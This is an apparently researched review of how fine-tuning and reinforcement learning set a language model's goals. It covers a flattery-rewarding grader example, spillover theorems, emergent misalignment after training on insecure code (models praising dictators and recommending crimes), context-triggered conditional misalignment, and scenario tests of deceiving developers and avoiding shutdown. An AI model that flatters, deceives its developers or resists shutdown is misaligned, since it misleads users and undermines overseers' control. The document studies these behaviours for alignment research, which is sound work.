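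Bfloat16 keeps so few digits that neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of that size may need about 60 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small updates add up. Without that copy, rounding discards each update that is too small to change the bfloat16 value.

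Rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that their software keeps precise running totals, yet reinforcement learning still left 36 to 92 percent of the stored weights unchanged, compared with at most 19 percent for supervised fine-tuning. They also compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, about 58 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, against roughly 43 percent expected by chance. This agreement disappeared when they rotated some of the pretrained weights without changing the model's outputs. The pretrained weights therefore influence where the visible changes fall, although they don't confine training to a fixed part of the network.

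*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) also argues against the idea that only a small subnetwork changes. In the two runs behind the sevenfold difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, many weights shifted, but none by more than 1 percent of the typical spread of its matrix's values.

### The closest policy that earns full reward

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a theorem that resembles the closest-solution theorem for linear models but measures distance in outputs. A policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. Suppose there are finitely many answers, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and the policies the model can represent form a convex family. Then, under some further conditions, policy-gradient training (the kind of reinforcement learning used here) converges to the policy π that always earns the reward and has the smallest

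KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the starting policy and the sum runs over all answers y.

The proof treats training as two alternating steps. First, sample answers from the current policy p and keep only the rewarded ones. For any policy q that gives only rewarded answers,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p restricted to rewarded answers) − ln(probability that p earns the reward).

The last term is the same for every q, so the closest such policy is p with the unrewarded answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. The second step fits the model to the remaining answers. Repeating the two steps leads to the closest policy if the model can represent the right kind of family and the fits are either exact or have errors that add up to a finite total.

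Suppose the assistant's base model answers a question truthfully with probability 0.2, with flattery with probability 0.6, and plainly wrongly with probability 0.2. A lenient grader rewards both the true answer and the flattering one. Removing the wrong answer and scaling up the others raises the probability of the true answer to 0.25 and of the flattering one to 0.75. The next table compares this policy with others that earn the full reward. Distances are in nats, the unit of KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms.

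| Policy | True | Flattering | Wrong | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Closest with full reward | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Flattering answers only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| True answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |

The closest policy still flatters three times as often as it tells the truth, as the base model did. Supervised training on true answers alone would produce the policy in the last row, which is seven times as far from the base model but is what the developer wants. If the grader stopped rewarding flattery, reinforcement learning would have to move the model the same 1.61 nats. On-policy training keeps the model close only when the reward permits a nearby policy, and here that policy mostly flatters.

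The theorem uses reverse KL, but forward KL predicted forgetting better. Forward KL would be infinite for every policy in the table except the base model, because the others never give the wrong answer that the base model sometimes gives. The two measures gave similar predictions for the small network, but the proof for reverse KL does not automatically apply to forward KL.

### Small steps overshoot the closest policy

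Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form the kind of family their proof needs, which may prevent exact convergence. There is also a problem in the simplest case, where the model has one adjustable score for each answer and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In ordinary policy-gradient training with small steps, each score changes at the rate

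probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

In the example the average reward is 0.8, so the true answer's score rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the flattering answer's at 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The wrong answer's score falls at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Both good answers earn the same reward, but the flattering one's score rises three times as fast because it comes up three times as often. The true answer even becomes slightly less likely at first, because the flattering answer's score rises so much faster.

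Fitting the model completely to the first set of rewarded answers would give the true answer 25 percent and the flattering answer 75 percent. Training instead takes a small step, then draws new samples from a policy that already leans further toward flattery. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1 percent, the flattering answer has reached about 90 percent and the true one has dropped to 9. When the wrong answer is down to 0.1 percent, the flattering answer is at about 97 percent and the true one at about 3, and the true answer would vanish if training continued forever. The theorem requires the fitting errors to add up to a finite total, but the wrong answer disappears too slowly for that.

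Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same effect for GRPO. For two rewarded answers, the expected logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities grows at each step in proportion to the difference between those probabilities. In a simulation with three correct answers, the model ended up concentrating on the one it had favored at the start. When the answers started with equal probabilities, one came up more often by chance and training amplified its lead. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that equal probabilities stay equal in a simple model, but only with exact gradients and a perfectly symmetric start.

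Training may also stop sampling a rare answer. If it draws 64 answers per question, an answer with a probability of 0.1 percent has only about a 6 percent chance of appearing. Lochab and colleagues counter this with a penalty that favors an even spread over all correct answers. In the example, this penalty would push the policy toward giving true and flattering answers equally often, which would weaken the base model's influence.

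So the theorem may understate how much the starting model matters. It predicts that the model keeps its original balance between rewarded answers, but small steps can turn a mild preference into an almost exclusive one. Language models are more complicated because their answers share weights, so training on one can raise the probability of another.

Experiments also show that choosing a nearby target isn't enough to keep a model close. Chen and colleagues trained some models on answers sampled once from the starting model, keeping only the correct ones. In principle, the target of this training is exactly the closest policy in the theorem. Yet those models forgot a lot, including the one that lost 34.6 points. One likely reason is that five samples per question poorly represent the range of a model's answers, so repeated training on them makes those particular texts too likely. Drawing new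 samples before each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

### From forgetting to goals

These results change the hypothesis that closeness to the starting point determines a fine-tuned model's goal, because a short distance in weight space is poor evidence that behavior has been preserved. A small KL divergence is better evidence. The starting model still matters, since on-policy training can only strengthen answers that the model samples. But forgetting is a loss of ability, and a model that forgets nothing can still change its goal, which is what it favors when two aims conflict. For example, it can keep all its knowledge of medicine and start telling patients what they want to hear.

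Low KL divergence on the training prompts can't distinguish two goals that call for the same answers on those prompts. If training never samples questions where the truth is unwelcome, the model's behaviour on them depends on how weight changes carry over from the prompts it was trained on, so the weights still matter even when distance is measured in outputs.

Applying the findings about forgetting to goals would require showing that a model whose outputs stay close to the original model's on training prompts also keeps its preferences on prompts where the goals conflict. The link between KL divergence and forgetting offers some support, because KL divergence measured on the new task predicts changes on quite different tasks. But the tests of forgetting mostly measure ability. Chen and colleagues included two tests of safe behavior, which are closer to tests of goals, but their measure of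 forgetting averages these with the other tests, which could hide a change in safe behavior.

An experiment by Chu and colleagues, recounted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comes closer to testing which rule a model learns. They trained a model to follow written routes through city streets by choosing compass directions, then tested it on choosing left or right instead. Reinforcement learning raised its per-step accuracy on this test from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3 percent. The supervised model had apparently learned a fixed link between phrases and compass directions, which fitted the training data as well as understanding the route did. But reinforcement learning may not be necessary to avoid this. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves for a simple model that supervised fine-tuning also generalizes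 to new problems when its training data sufficiently cover the methods needed to solve them.

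## Can a small change in weights change behavior broadly?

A small change in a model's weights can change its behavior on inputs that have little to do with the fine-tuning data. This has been proved for networks in the kernel regime, where they behave like their linear approximations. In language models, fine-tuning on insecure code has sometimes led to harmful answers about unrelated subjects, although researchers disagree about how robust the effect is and what causes it.

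### The nearest solution can disturb other outputs

In the two-weight example, the pretrained weights are (3, 0), the training input is (1, 2), and fine-tuning adds (0.6, 1.2) to the weights. The output on any other input (a, b) shifts by 0.6a + 1.2b. The score of a pleasing falsehood, (1, 0), rises by 0.6 even though no such answer appeared in training. The score of (2, −1), a very pleasing answer that is the opposite of true, doesn't change, because 0.6 × 2 − 1.2 = 0. The score of (2, 4) rises by 6, twice as much as the training answer's score rises.

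A more distant solution can disturb other outputs less than the nearest one does. Adding (0, 1.5) to the weights would also fit the training example and would leave the scores of pleasing falsehoods unchanged. Gradient descent doesn't end there because that solution is slightly farther away, at a distance of 1.5 instead of 1.34. A developer who wanted this solution could add the pleasing falsehood to the training data, with its current score of 3 as the target.

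### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that under certain conditions fine-tuning unavoidably changes the model's output on inputs the developer doesn't mean to affect. They define spillover as half the average squared change in output over a population of these inputs.

How large the spillover must be depends on a quantity they call tangent-space overlap. In the kernel regime, fine-tuning moves the weights almost entirely within the span of the training examples' slopes, which measure how steeply each output rises with each weight. Pick a direction v in that span, move the weights one unit along it, and average the squared change in output over the population. The overlap γ² is the smallest average that any direction in the span produces:

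γ² = min (v·Kv) / |v|²,

where K is the population average of ∇f(x; θ₀)∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ. In the two-weight example, the span contains only multiples of (1, 2). One unit of movement along it changes the score of (1, 0) by about 0.45, so γ² is 0.2 for a population of pleasing falsehoods. It is 0.8 for unwelcome truths and 0 for (2, −1).

The theorem states that if fine-tuning fits the training examples,

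spillover ≥ c × (γ|r| / σ)².

Here r is the list of the pretrained model's errors on the training examples, σ is the most that one unit of movement can change the outputs on those examples, and c is a constant. For pleasing falsehoods, the squared term is 0.36, and the actual spillover is half that.

The proof starts with how far the weights must move to correct the model's errors. One unit of movement changes the training outputs by at most about σ, so the weights must move by at least roughly |r|/σ. If the errors are small to begin with, the slopes barely change along the way, and nearly all of this movement stays within the original span. A movement within the span changes the population's outputs, on average, by at least γ times its length. The last step is to show that the network's nonlinearity can't cancel this change if the movement is short enough.

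Theorists usually rely on closeness to the starting weights to show that training is well behaved. Awasthi and colleagues instead use it to show that training can't avoid the overlap, because weights that stay close have no other directions to move in. A penalty on distance doesn't remove the problem. It doesn't change the slopes, and if the model still learns the examples, its weights must move far enough to correct its errors.

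Spillover in this sense includes changes that a developer would welcome. A developer who trains a model to tell the truth about arithmetic may hope that it will also tell the truth about medicine, and overlap would help with that. The theorem gives a minimum size for the change but does not show whether the change is good or bad.

The bound also gets weaker as the fine-tuning data grow, because γ² is a minimum over all directions in the span and each new example can add a direction. Suppose the training set also contained (2, −1) with a target of 6, which the pretrained model already predicts. Training would still add (0.6, 1.2) to the weights, and the score of a pleasing falsehood would still rise by 0.6. But the guaranteed spillover would drop to zero, because the span would now cover the whole plane, including the direction (0, 1), which has no effect on pleasing falsehoods.

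### Tests on small networks

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model and on a small network with one attention layer. They pretrained each model on 5,000 examples from two populations, A and B, then changed the labels of a few examples from A and fine-tuned on those. The inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the populations shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, going from no shared directions to all six raised the average squared change on B from about 0.003 to 0.156 in the linear model, and from 0.006 to 0.149 in the attention network.

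Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights made the attention network's weights move much less, but spillover remained large when the populations overlapped heavily. In another experiment, spillover grew as the inputs in B moved farther from those in A, so distance between inputs doesn't reliably prevent spillover.

These results are less surprising than they may sound. When A and B share all six directions, they are in effect the same population, so the experiment is counting ordinary generalization as spillover. In the distance experiment, the inputs in B were farther away because they were larger, and larger inputs amplify any change in the weights, just as (2, 4) shifted twice as much as (1, 2). The experiments support the mechanism, but Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that confirming it for language models would require a more detailed study.

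### Emergent misalignment and weird generalization

The best-known case of spillover in a language model comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. The effect, which they called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

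*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the insecure-code result and found that incorrect advice in other fields caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change behavior broadly. In an experiment that Awasthi and colleagues cite, fine-tuning a model to use archaic names for birds gave it a 19th-century persona that also appeared in answers unrelated to birds. The researchers who found this call it weird generalization.

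Training very few weights can produce emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced it in a 14-billion-weight model with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest rank possible. But they multiplied the adapter's output by a large factor, so the small number of trained weights doesn't show that the model stayed close to its starting weights.

The spillover theorem doesn't cover these experiments because it assumes squared error and far fewer training outputs than weights. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so 6,000 answers of 100 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would give 60 billion outputs. Most open models that researchers have used to study the effect have fewer weights than that. Overlapping slopes could still cause the effect, but only experiments can show whether they do.

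### Is there a narrower solution nearby?

A model can fit a data set of bad financial advice by giving bad advice about money and good advice about everything else. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find such a solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, using learning rate schedules with smooth declines, restarts and repeated cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

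On the 24 standard questions, the largest such gap was about 17 points out of 100. Most of this was noise, and with 200 or more questions the gap was at most about 4 points. Runs that fitted the bad advice more closely were generally more misaligned, whatever the schedule. This doesn't rule out a narrower solution, since all the runs started from the same weights and trained the same kind of adapter on the same data. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same minimum.

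Other training methods do produce narrower solutions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on four data sets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They compared several safeguards by measuring misaligned answers, averaged over the four data sets, both on general questions and within the subject of the training data.

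| Safeguard | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned within the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Penalty on KL divergence from the starting model | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Penalty on distance between internal features | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| 5 percent selected benign data | 1.0% | 36.3% |

With benign data mixed in, the model learned the bad behavior within the training subject as well as before but hardly showed it elsewhere. The extra data rule out the broad solution, so training reaches a narrower one, as it does when the pleasing falsehood is added with its current score in the two-weight example. Kaczér and colleagues selected benign examples whose answers an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did.

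But the narrower solution may not be as narrow as it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mix of insecure code and benign data appeared aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a system prompt set up a coding context. The rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code. Mixing in benign data may therefore confine the bad behavior to certain contexts, some of which a standard test would miss.

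### Does staying closer help?

The KL penalty in the table reduced broad misalignment by more than 90 percent, which suggests that keeping outputs close to the starting model's protects against it. The penalty also roughly halved how much the model learned within the training subject. On an arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of the operators, it stopped the model from learning anything, because success required outputs very different from the starting model's. The penalty on internal features had almost no effect on either broad misalignment or learning within the training subject, so it may have been too weak.

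Stopping training early may also prevent broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and repeated the experiment on 12 open models, of which only two became misaligned in both runs. They saved each open model at intervals during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, showed no significant broad misalignment at step 8 of 40, when it had already reached 93 percent of its final skill at writing insecure code. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last version without it had learned 93 percent of the task on average, and 75 percent in the worst case. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save intermediate versions, a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss in task performance.

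Both methods probably leave the weights closer to where they started, so these findings seem to contradict the claim that keeping the weights close can't prevent spillover. They also don't fit the simplest linear model, one trained on a single example. Its outputs all shift in proportion, so by the time it was 93 percent of the way to fitting the example, every other output would have made 93 percent of its shift. A linear model trained on many examples can learn some directions later than others, which might explain the delay. Or the tendency toward harmful answers may have grown throughout training and become statistically detectable only late. Zhang and colleagues saw a smoother pattern, in which misalignment usually grew with the drop in the logarithm of the loss.

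### Predicting which answers will change

If overlapping slopes cause the spread, a model should change most on prompts whose slopes resemble those of the training data. The slopes for a layer's weights combine the activations entering the layer with the error signals coming back from the output, so two prompts with similar activations tend to have similar slopes unless their error signals differ.

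Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that activations predict where misalignment appears. They took 822 user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and, before any fine-tuning, measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning. When the researchers rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average.

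That correlation probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer that worked best. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning and explained 20 to 50 percent of the variance. The starting model therefore substantially influences which answers go wrong, but at least half of the variation has other causes, including the fine-tuning data.

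Direct measurements of the gradients are harder to interpret. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of harmful answers on other subjects. The gradient of a random insecure example was closer to those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a random secure example 86.5 percent of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4 percent in a Qwen model, against 50 percent by chance. But both models had already been fine-tuned on insecure code, whereas the theorem concerns gradients at the starting weights.

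Nadaf measured the effect of the first training step on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. A step on insecure code made misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones, and in 69 percent of prompt groups this effect was larger than that of a step on the same code with an educational purpose. The difference was about 7 percent of the shared effect, and a step on ordinary, harmless chat had a stronger effect in the same direction than either. After full training, the models trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the educational version. Overlap at the start of training seems to be common to almost any text, so it can explain why fine-tuning affects unrelated answers but not why some data make them harmful.

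### How robust is the effect?

Some of the reported features of emergent misalignment come from flaws in the experiments. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. Earlier work had also linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, but they found that the two didn't reliably coincide. They conclude that the effect is less robust than reported, though they did reproduce it.

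In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on eight open models and 13 data sets. They looked for eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, using prompts outside the subject of the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no effect, so the misbehavior seems to come from the bad answers in the data rather than from fine-tuning in general.

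Fine-tuning affected the models very differently. Domingues and colleagues score each model by how much its misbehavior increased, as a fraction of the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.57, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.31, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3.8's low score may have a technical cause, because the adapters left an important part of most of its layers unchanged. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

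The benchmark also detects misbehavior that the eight questions from the original experiment miss. On average across the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but raised the score for discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior. A low rate on a few questions is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning had only a narrow effect.

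### Does proximity or simplicity explain the breadth?

A preference for simple functions and a preference for staying close to the pretrained weights can each explain why bad behavior spreads. "Give harmful answers" is a shorter rule than "give harmful answers only when writing code", so simplicity favors the broader rule. Closeness to the pretrained weights also favors it if the pretrained model represents harmfulness in general more strongly than harmfulness in code.

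Suppose a linear model scores harmful answers using one feature for harm of any kind and another for harmful code. If the pretrained model represents general harm three times as strongly as harmful code, a piece of harmful code has features (3, 1) and a piece of harmful advice has (3, 0). The smallest weight change that raises the code's score by 2 is (0.6, 0.2), which also raises the advice's score by 1.8. If the strengths are reversed, the code has features (1, 3) and the advice has (1, 0), and the same training raises the advice's score by only 0.2. The nearest solution can therefore be broad or narrow, depending on which feature the pretrained model represents more strongly. A from-scratch simplicity prior would predict the broad rule in both cases.

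Proximity fits better with the large differences between models, the differences between data sets, and the success in predicting answers from the starting model's activations. Domingues and colleagues found that misbehavior after fine-tuning takes different forms, whereas it should look much the same if fine-tuning taught every model the same simple rule. Li and colleagues found that the internal changes behind misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice but nearly unrelated for medical advice and insecure code. This evidence is not decisive, because the models also differed in architecture and post-training, and no one varied the pretraining alone.

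Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Kaczér and colleagues add that the broad solution needed a smaller change to the weights, as proximity predicts. But the change may be small because the pretrained model already has a general concept of harmful behavior, which would also make the broad rule simpler for that model. If "simple" means simple given what the model has already learned, proximity and simplicity make nearly the same prediction here.

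Nadaf tested whether broad misalignment depends on such a concept. He found a few directions in the starting model's activations that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one, and removed them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Preventing certain weights from changing along the same directions left the rate at 26.6 percent, though that test trained fewer parts of the network. Removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice at all, so the experiment doesn't show that one can prevent broad misalignment and keep the narrow behavior.

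## Does fine-tuning reuse proxies the pretrained model already represents?

Fine-tuning often reuses proxies the pretrained model already represents. When two goals fit the fine-tuning data equally well, models tend to acquire the one that earlier training made easier to represent, and changing the earlier training can change which goal they acquire. But a few fine-tuning examples that contradict an inherited goal can override it. Most experiments that vary the starting model also change what the model knows, so they show that pretraining matters but not that closeness in weight space is the reason.

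### Four predictions

If fine-tuning ends near the weights it started from, one would expect four things:

- Two models with different starting weights should acquire different goals from the same ambiguous data. In the two-weight example, training from (0, 0) produced a model that favored truth, and training from (3, 0) produced one that favored pleasing.
- A model should respond to an ambiguous reward by relying on whichever proxy it represents most accessibly. A feature is accessible if a small change in the weights makes the outputs depend on it, so that the model can fit the data through that feature with little movement.
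- Reversing an inherited disposition should take more training than adding a compatible one, because the weights have farther to go.
- Undoing a small part of the update should bring back the old behavior, because most of the original network is still there.

The expectations about reversing and undoing follow less directly than they seem to. Suppose each training step removes a tenth of the remaining error. Moving a score from 3 to −3 (an error of 6) then takes 39 steps to get within 0.1 of the target, while moving one from 0 to 3 (an error of 3) takes 33. Doubling the distance therefore adds less than a fifth to the number of steps. Reversal is much slower in a diagonal network, where an inherited coefficient must shrink almost to zero before it can change sign.

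Undoing a tenth of an update to a linear model undoes only a tenth of the change in each output. The model that started at (0.5, 0) and ended at (1.6, 2.2) would favor truth until we removed about 55 percent of its update. A small reversal can restore the old behavior only if the model favors the new one only slightly, or if a few weights account for most of the change.

### How accessible a feature has to be

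In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering and colleagues tested whether accessibility predicts which feature a fine-tuned model uses. In their classification tasks, a target feature always predicts the label and a spurious feature usually does. They counted a feature as more extractable if fewer bits were needed to communicate its values to someone who can see the model's internal representations. They also varied how many training examples had the spurious feature without the target. In the assistant's case, the target feature would be whether an answer is true, the spurious feature would be whether it is pleasing, and the examples that separate the two would be pleasing falsehoods.

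In one study, researchers fine-tuned several language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the better the models did on test sentences. The rank correlation between the two was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. When the target was easier to extract, models learned the right rule even if the training data didn't favor it. When the target was much harder to extract, they needed many counterexamples.

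A network whose only pretrained part was its word vectors showed almost no such relation, with a correlation of 0.14. This suggests that extractability matters most when pretraining has already built the features. But Lovering and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers, so an easily extracted feature may have an advantage whatever made it easy to extract. They didn't test whether changing a feature's extractability changes how the fine-tuned model behaves.

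Jain, Kirk and colleagues came closer to a causal test in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024) by varying how often models used a skill during pretraining. They pretrained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. Some of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a, so on these a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

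When only 0.1 percent of the counts in pretraining were of b, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When the share was 10 or 30 percent, it learned to count b's properly, even if the shortcut worked in most of the fine-tuning strings. The fine-tuning data were the same, so pretraining determined which rule the model learned. This fits proximity bias, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a model learns a task more easily if it has already been trained on it.

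### Wrappers around old capabilities

Jain and colleagues then looked inside the models that had learned the shortcut. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of their ability to count a's and made them worse at the new task. A simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the models' internal activity. They concluded that fine-tuning had left the old capability in place and added a small "wrapper" that changed how the model used it. The old capability survived best when the learning rate was low.

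A similar test used small language models that write children's stories. The models were fine-tuned to avoid plot twists, then trained to write them again. The most thorough of the three fine-tuning methods cut the share of stories with a twist to 12 percent, the same as in a model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of retraining, 56 percent of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31 percent for the model pretrained without them. By 3,000 steps, the shares were 75 and 81 percent.

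Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories. The training loss is stronger evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, to a level that the models without twists in pretraining never reached.

Later work found something like a wrapper in larger models, but also a reason to doubt that all kinds of fine-tuning produce one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, to their originals. Fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity in a nearly constant direction that revealed what the training had been about, even on unrelated web text. Removing the shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text.

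The paper attributes the shift to overfitting on data that all share one theme, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data mostly removed the shift. It warns that models trained on such narrow data may be poor stand-ins for models with broad chat training. The same caution applies to wrappers, since training an assistant on millions of varied conversations may change the old capabilities more thoroughly than training a small model to count one letter.

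### Same fine-tuning, different starting point

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran perhaps the cleanest test of whether a model's starting point changes the goal it learns in fine-tuning. Midtraining is extra training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model had to assign trading voyages to crews in a fictional world. One set of documents described dispatchers who maximize profit, and another described dispatchers who follow a charter that favors qualified crews with the least recent work and never mentions cost.

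Two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, were midtrained, each on 190 million tokens from a different set. Both then had the same general instruction training and the same 8,192 example assignments, in which the cheapest crew was always the one the charter would choose. On new assignments where the two rules disagreed, the first copy chose the more profitable crew 92 percent of the time, and the second followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

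A fixed preference for simple functions can't explain this, because it would lead both copies to the same goal. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance in weight space. The documents taught the two copies different rules, and each copy may just have applied its own. Nobody measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once, and no amount of midtraining they tried affected a smaller model with 4 billion weights.

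The effect also depended on the training method. Another experiment added the weight changes from midtraining to a finished assistant, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments. After supervised fine-tuning, the model with charter midtraining followed the charter 34 points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheaper crew. When models could reason first, the one with charter midtraining often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, but still picked the cheaper crew.

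The starting point may still have mattered here, because earlier training had also shaped the finished assistant. "Choose the cheapest" is a common idea in human text and a simple rule to apply, while the charter is invented and has several tie-breaking steps. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, so it may have amplified an older preference for low prices. We can't tell from the experiment whether the model favoured low prices over the charter because that rule was familiar or because it was simple.

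### Pretraining on stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened much earlier, during pretraining, to change the weights that fine-tuning starts from. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added about 1 percent synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices and behaving well for one model, and badly for the other.

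The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving a developer or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents were based on only some of these scenarios. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios used for the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
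| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training, several billion tokens in total, with about 2 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The starting models' differences still affected behaviour afterwards: when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on extra stories about aligned AI.

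But the safety examples in post-training concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Nearly any theory of fine-tuning would predict that a disposition survives if nothing in the data bears on it. One result also contradicts the idea that models simply inherit their dispositions from earlier training. Before post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions most often of the four. Afterward, it chose them less often than the model trained on ordinary text.

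When Tice and colleagues added documents about aligned AI only in the final 1 percent of base-model training, the post-trained model without the special prompt chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents were there from the beginning. Training on the documents briefly, just before fine-tuning, can therefore have almost as much effect as training on them throughout, as we would expect if only the weights at the start of fine-tuning mattered. Each pretraining run was too expensive to repeat, so we don't know how much results normally vary between runs.

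OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini, on the same documents, then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. On the original scenarios, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On seven chat tests, the model trained on documents about aligned AI mostly scored about the same as the one trained on documents about misaligned AI. In tests where the model acted as an agent, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without such documents.

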